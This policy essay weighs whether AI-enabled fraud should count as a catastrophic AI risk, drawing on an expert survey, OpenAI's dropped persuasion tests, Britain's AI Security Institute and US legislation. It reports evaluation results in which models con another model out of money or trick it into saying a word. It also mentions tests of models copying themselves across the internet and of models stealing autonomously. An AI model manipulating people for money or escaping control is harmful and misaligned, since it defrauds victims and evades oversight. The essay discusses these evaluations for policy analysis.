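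Another approach is to set a limit on the chance of catastrophe instead of ranking risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require action. Saeri and colleagues cite dam safety guidelines for this. An engineer who finds that a dam is likely to fail does not need to compare that risk with other local harms before acting. Under such a limit, $5 billion of fraud every year might never count, because it would stay far below the level defined as catastrophic.

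Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the most capable models until better tests exist. Under this principle, if an action might cause severe harm and scientists do not agree that it is safe, the people proposing it must show that it is. This is a reasonable response to deep uncertainty about one dangerous release, but it is much less useful for dividing a budget between several speculative disasters, because anyone can describe a $100 trillion catastrophe with a yearly probability of 0.01%, an expected cost of $10 billion a year, and nobody can show that the probability is wrong.

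Fraud also has a worst case. If there were a 2% chance each year that automated scams would outpace banks' defenses and take an extra $100 billion, that would add $2 billion to fraud's expected annual cost. Advocates of a narrow list are sometimes tempted to compare an average year of fraud with the worst imaginable year of another risk, which is unfair because it leaves out fraud's worst case.

The larger risk is also not always the best one to spend money on. Suppose a developer could use the same budget either to cut AI-added fraud by 2% or to reduce the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.995%. Cutting fraud would save $100 million a year and reducing the chance of disaster would save an expected $50 million, even though the disaster has twice the expected cost.

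### What 272 experts were rating

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, led from MIT and the University of Queensland and published in June 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to compare fraud with other AI risks on one scale. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This one had three rounds between September and November 2025 and covered 24 risks. For each risk in their area of knowledge, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new measures against AI risks and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

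MIT reports that, without new measures, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With the measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

The five risks rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information, with mean scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5. The category "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" ranked below them, so its mean score was no higher than 3.44. With the new measures in place, its estimated chance of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%. MIT's *Delphi findings* charts the full distribution for each risk.

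The 5% estimate covers more than the chance that scams will cost $100 billion, though supporters of inclusion could reasonably quote it, since at face value even 5% is startling for fraud. The category also includes blackmail, the creation of humiliating or sexual imagery, and the manipulation of people's beliefs, and the definition shown to the experts gave plagiarism as an example. An expert who gave this category a high chance of catastrophe might have been thinking mainly about manipulation. The catastrophic level was just as broad, covering ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy.

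The financial part of the scale fits fraud especially badly. The pilot set the threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion, partly because estimates already put the current damage from some risks above $10 billion a year, citing the GovAI work on cybercrime as evidence. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. Gallup's estimate that Americans lost $68 billion to scams in 2025 falls in this gap.

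The level descriptions also do not specify whether to count losses from one event, one year or all five years. If American losses to scams involving AI continued at $3 billion to $23 billion a year, they would total $15 billion to $115 billion over five years. An expert who added up five years of worldwide losses could easily have reached $100 billion, but reaching that figure in a single event would have required a much more extraordinary fraud.

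The averages can hide wide disagreement. Ninety-three participants listed fraud as an area of expertise. If 85 of them had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other eight at 50%, the mean would have been about 6%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They also warn that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than good forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. People who divide 100 points among five boxes may also be reluctant to leave any box nearly empty, which would help explain why all 24 risks passed 5%, including ones as different as environmental damage and poor transparency.

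Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and caution that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The risks also overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The paper reports that the panel's judgments broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is good agreement for many purposes, but a factor of ten is also the difference between 0.1% and 1%, which was enough to reverse the ranking of fraud and the trillion-dollar disaster.

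The study gives more support to those who want developers to take responsibility for fraud. The panel rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks, and agreement was especially common for malicious uses, which include fraud. But the experts could assign responsibility to only seven kinds of actor, such as developers, governments and users of AI. Banks and telephone companies had no categories of their own, so the panel could not directly say that they should take the lead.

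## What the classification changes in policy

AI companies test for different things and publish different results depending on which risks they classify as catastrophic. The clearest evidence of the classification's effects comes from OpenAI, which tracked a fraud-related risk for sixteen months and then stopped, and from the British government, which gave its AI institute a team on crime. Nobody has shown that the classification changes how much money scammers steal. One prediction is that in the United States, the scope of "catastrophic risk" could also determine which state laws a federal statute preempts.

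### The persuasion tests that OpenAI dropped

In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, CBRN threats and model autonomy. A model was rated Medium for persuasion if its output was about as persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a random stranger. OpenAI wrote that such a model would be a significant aid to "typical scams or spear phishers", comparable to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce.

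OpenAI therefore tested models for persuasion before releasing them. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* gives results for MakeMePay, the con-artist game with $100 at stake. GPT-4.5 got some money in 57% of 1,000 conversations, the highest rate of the models compared, partly because it often asked for as little as $2 or $3. Deep research, an OpenAI system that browses the web and writes long reports, succeeded less often but took more money, 21% of the total at stake. Another game scored models on tricking a second model into saying a particular word.

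In February 2025 OpenAI rated both systems Medium for persuasion. Two months later it removed the category from the framework, so it no longer had to run the persuasion tests, publish a rating or hold back a model whose rating was too high.

The duty to hold a model back had never applied to ordinary scams, though. OpenAI mentioned scammers at the Medium level, and it could still release a model with that rating. The next level, High, required the persuasive power of a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI's main worry there was elections. A model could therefore have helped fraudsters a great deal without its persuasion rating delaying its release. In 2025 the public mainly lost information about how well each new model could persuade another model to hand over money.

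OpenAI itself had doubts about that information. It wrote in the *Deep research* system card that it was reconsidering its approach, because real persuasion also depends on personalisation, mass distribution and repeated contact. It added that deep research was too slow and expensive for mass campaigns, so anyone planning one would probably choose a cheaper model. A high score on the game therefore did not show that a scam compound would want to use the model.

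OpenAI continued some of its work on persuasion after April 2025. It kept investigating misuse and has since banned accounts belonging to Cambodian scam networks. It also pointed to its role in C2PA, a group that sets standards for documenting where images and recordings come from, and to its support for bills on the subject in Florida and California. Such documentation could help expose a fake video, but it would do little about a romance-baiting scam conducted by text.

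Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* quotes Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, defending the change: "The purpose of the framework is to focus on catastrophic risks." She added that the framework was only part of OpenAI's safety work.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions from outside experts, who disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children or people who know little about AI. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it was reasonable to address the problem through OpenAI's terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate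 before release. Most of the discussion was about propaganda and elections, and theft hardly came up.

European rules have since led OpenAI to put manipulation back on one of its risk lists, but not to resume testing for it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It is still developing an approach for harmful manipulation, and believes that monitoring after release may work better than evaluation beforehand. If a legislator added fraud to a list of catastrophic risks, developers could likewise list it without testing for it, unless the law also specified a test.

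Cybersecurity stayed on the tracked list, and its classification visibly affected a model release, whereas persuasion never came close to triggering anything similar. After OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the release. The rating may not have been the only cause, since staff had said earlier that week that the company was already slowing its testing to improve security. The framework requires safeguards for a model at the critical level even during development.

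### Britain's institute takes on crime

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also gain a criminal misuse team, working jointly with the Home Office.

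Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with its new team and narrower remit. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was addressing bias through other programmes, including a challenge fund for technical and social solutions to discrimination.

Critics objected mainly to what the institute had dropped. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025) reports that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing. Neither complaint was about the addition of fraud.

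The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists criminal misuse as one of six risk areas, alongside cyber misuse, dual-use science, autonomous systems, societal resilience and attempts to influence people. The institute chose these areas because they could cause severe and widespread harm and threaten national security, and it sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. It can therefore study scams and biological weapons in the same programme without deciding whether scams are catastrophic.

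In its early crime tests, researchers put single questions to a range of models, and another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The later fraud study by Mai and colleagues was much more demanding. For each crime, it simulated three kinds of criminal (a lone amateur, a lone person with technical skills and an organised group), each making a sequence of twelve requests. The researchers also checked the automatic grader against human experts on whether a criminal could use an answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with the experts was 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves.

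The research agenda postpones tests of generated audio, images and video, and a comparison with people using internet search. According to the AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, the team was recruiting a leader, a scientist and an engineer, partly to build tests for generated media and AI agents. The government would probably learn more about fraud from those tests than from another round of written questions.

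The study's finding of minimal uplift is useful to people who want fraud left out of catastrophic-risk rules, but the study was done because a government decided to examine fraud alongside more extreme dangers. The team also tells developers about weak refusals, though it has not shown that this work has prevented any fraud, and Britain has no frontier-AI law requiring developers to respond.

UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce* describes recommendations the Turing Institute made after the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The Turing Institute wanted the AI Security Institute to treat fraud as an immediate priority for misuse testing. It also wanted police to keep a central database of the AI tools criminals use, a record that would not depend on what victims notice.

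Most public money for fighting fraud comes from a different source. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy* commits more than £250 million between 2026 and 2029 to combating fraud against individuals and businesses. It estimates that this fraud cost the economy £14.4 billion in 2023–2024. The government could justify the spending by the size of those losses, whether or not it regarded AI-enabled fraud as a catastrophic AI risk.

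### Scam bills and frontier bills

American legislators mostly write separate bills about scams and about frontier models. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for several kinds of fraud committed with AI. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would create a Treasury-led task force to study AI in financial services and report to Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme.

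| Measure | Who has to act | Main duty | Agency | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Courts and prosecutors | Heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI | Justice Department | Introduced November 2025 |
| Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act | Financial regulators | Study the problem and recommend remedies | Treasury | Introduced February 2025 |
| Pennsylvania's digital forgery law | Courts and prosecutors | Punish people who use a forged digital likeness to defraud someone | State and local prosecutors | Enacted July 2025 |
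| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers | Submit advanced models for testing before release | Energy Department | Introduced September 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | In force since January 2026 |

The scam measures in the table place no duties on model developers. They punish criminals after the theft or have officials study the problem, while the frontier measures require developers to act before anyone has lost money. Moving fraud into the frontier group would therefore change who is responsible and when they have to act.

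Shifting from longer prison sentences to testing rules for developers might be useful if the criminals are out of reach. A longer American sentence means little to a syndicate in Myanmar, but a developer in San Francisco has to obey a testing rule. But the rule would cover only certain large developers, and criminals can also use older models or models released abroad. Longer sentences would apply to anyone the police can catch, whatever software they used.

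Regulators can also act on scams without a new statute. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an artificial voice under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use one. The commission could do this without anyone classifying voice cloning as a catastrophic risk. However, the ruling did not stop criminals who were willing to break the law.

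### Which state laws would survive

A federal statute can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By June 2026, Congress was negotiating a deal that would combine preemption with online safety legislation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

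Anthropic (2026) argued that Congress should not override state laws without first enacting a rigorous federal regime for catastrophic risks. Even then, it proposed, federal law should displace state law only in the functions that Congress had expressly taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts would resolve ambiguity in favour of the states. Complying with the federal rules would not make a developer immune from claims under state law.

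Suppose a state required frontier developers to test whether their models help with romance-baiting scams. If Congress followed Anthropic's approach, that law's survival could depend on whether the federal definition of catastrophic risk included fraud.

| State law | Federal definition leaves fraud out | Federal definition includes fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must test frontier models for help with scams | Probably survives | Probably overridden |
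| Criminals who use deepfakes face longer sentences | Survives | Survives |
| Banks must refund certain scam victims | Survives | Survives |
| Victims can sue a developer under ordinary state law | Survives | Survives |

Supporters of including fraud could therefore get the definition they want but end up with a weaker test. A demanding federal fraud test would be better than separate state tests because it would apply nationwide. But if Congress listed fraud in the definition and left the details of testing to each developer, states would lose the power to require a stricter test.

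Anthropic's proposal has a further complication. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, which includes autonomous theft by deception. Its testing duties, however, cover only the four risks on Anthropic's own list, and fraud is not one of them. If a model stole $2 billion on its own in a single incident, the developer might have to report a catastrophe that it had never had to test for. (An agency could avoid this by treating autonomous theft as loss of control, as OpenAI does in its legal framework.)

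The same mismatch could create a gap in state law. If "catastrophic-risk testing" meant testing for anything within the definition, Congress would displace California's requirement to assess autonomous theft without replacing it. The requirement would survive if the term meant testing for only the four listed risks. Anthropic's rule about ambiguity favours this second reading, but legislators could remove the ambiguity by stating whether preemption covers everything in the definition or only the listed risks.

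The definition of catastrophic risk affects preemption only if Congress ties preemption to catastrophic risk. A statute that overrode every state rule on the development of AI models would displace a state fraud test whether or not the definition included fraud.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics think the category of catastrophic risk serves AI companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares these companies with tobacco firms, whose executives answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives talk about future dangers so that present ones look small and only the companies seem able to control their inventions.

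His main evidence is a sequence of events. In early 2023, European politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information while negotiating the AI Act. Technology executives then signed open letters about losing control of civilisation and about extinction. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the language of one of those letters and praising voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

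The order of events suggests that the letters had an effect, but that effect can't be separated from those of ordinary lobbying and the release of much more capable models in the same months. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is unlikely and that executives simply noticed a story that worked. Anthropic's 2026 proposal fits his account badly, because the company used catastrophic risk to argue for binding rules on itself, with fines tied to revenue. A sceptic could answer that the proposal still gives Anthropic no new federal duty to test for fraud.

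Researchers can more easily test whether such talk changes what the public worries about. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate effects on society, and others read about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how concerned they were about different risks.

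Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants overall were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that alarming headlines distract people from present problems, at least in the short term. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because the headlines about present harm covered problems such as discrimination and misinformation. A brief survey also cannot reproduce years of news coverage.

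The larger limitation is that people can tell a survey they are very concerned about both extinction and scams, while policymakers have to divide limited time and staff between them. A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing, and a finance ministry cannot give the same ten posts to two teams. A better experiment would ask people to divide a fixed budget between the two problems after reading the headlines, although it would still measure voters' preferences, which legislators often ignore.

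Researchers could use official records to test whether attention to catastrophic risk has distracted governments from fraud. They could track hearings, staff and appropriations for consumer fraud before and after 2023, and compare the trends with those for a crime that has little to do with AI. If spending on fraud fell behind as officials took up catastrophic risk, that would support the claim of distraction. Britain's new fraud strategy shows that a government can fund both, but Britain might have spent more on fraud if it had never opened an AI institute.

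The best example of displacement so far is OpenAI's removal of persuasion as a risk category. The company wanted to concentrate on the most severe risks, so it dropped a test of how well models could con someone. The loss was real but fairly small, because the test was imperfect, only one company was involved, and that company continued to ban scammers.

### Does common crime dilute work on disasters?

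Supporters of exclusion predict the opposite, that adding fraud would take scarce staff and attention from rarer and worse dangers. No study appears to have measured this. Direct evidence would be that an organisation did less or worse work on, say, biological weapons after it took on common crime, while a similar organisation that did not take it on showed no such decline.

OpenAI's old system cards provide a little evidence that persuasion testing does not divert much effort from testing for other risks. The GPT-4.5 card lists six biological and chemical evaluations and only two for persuasion. Both persuasion tests were automated games between models, which take little staff time once someone has built them. Without them, the company might still have had time to build a seventh biological test. A serious fraud test could also take far more work, especially if it involved weeks of conversation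 with human volunteers, so the effort diverted would depend on which test a law required.

Britain's institute added a crime team on a known date, but it is hard to tell how this affected its work on extreme risks. That work clearly continued, since the institute's research agenda reports more than 80 automated cyber evaluations and a set of 50 tasks on whether a model can copy itself across the internet. However, the agenda gives no comparable figures from before the change, and the institute does not publish the full scope of its research for security reasons. The institute also dropped bias from its remit at the same time, so any change in its other work could not be attributed to the crime team alone.

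Developers could settle much of this by publishing how much staff time goes to each risk. Meta's figures would be the most informative, because it has added scams to its catastrophic outcomes but still has to design the tests. If it published how many people worked on biological and cyber risks before and after it built those tests, outsiders could see whether it hired more people for the new work or used its existing teams.
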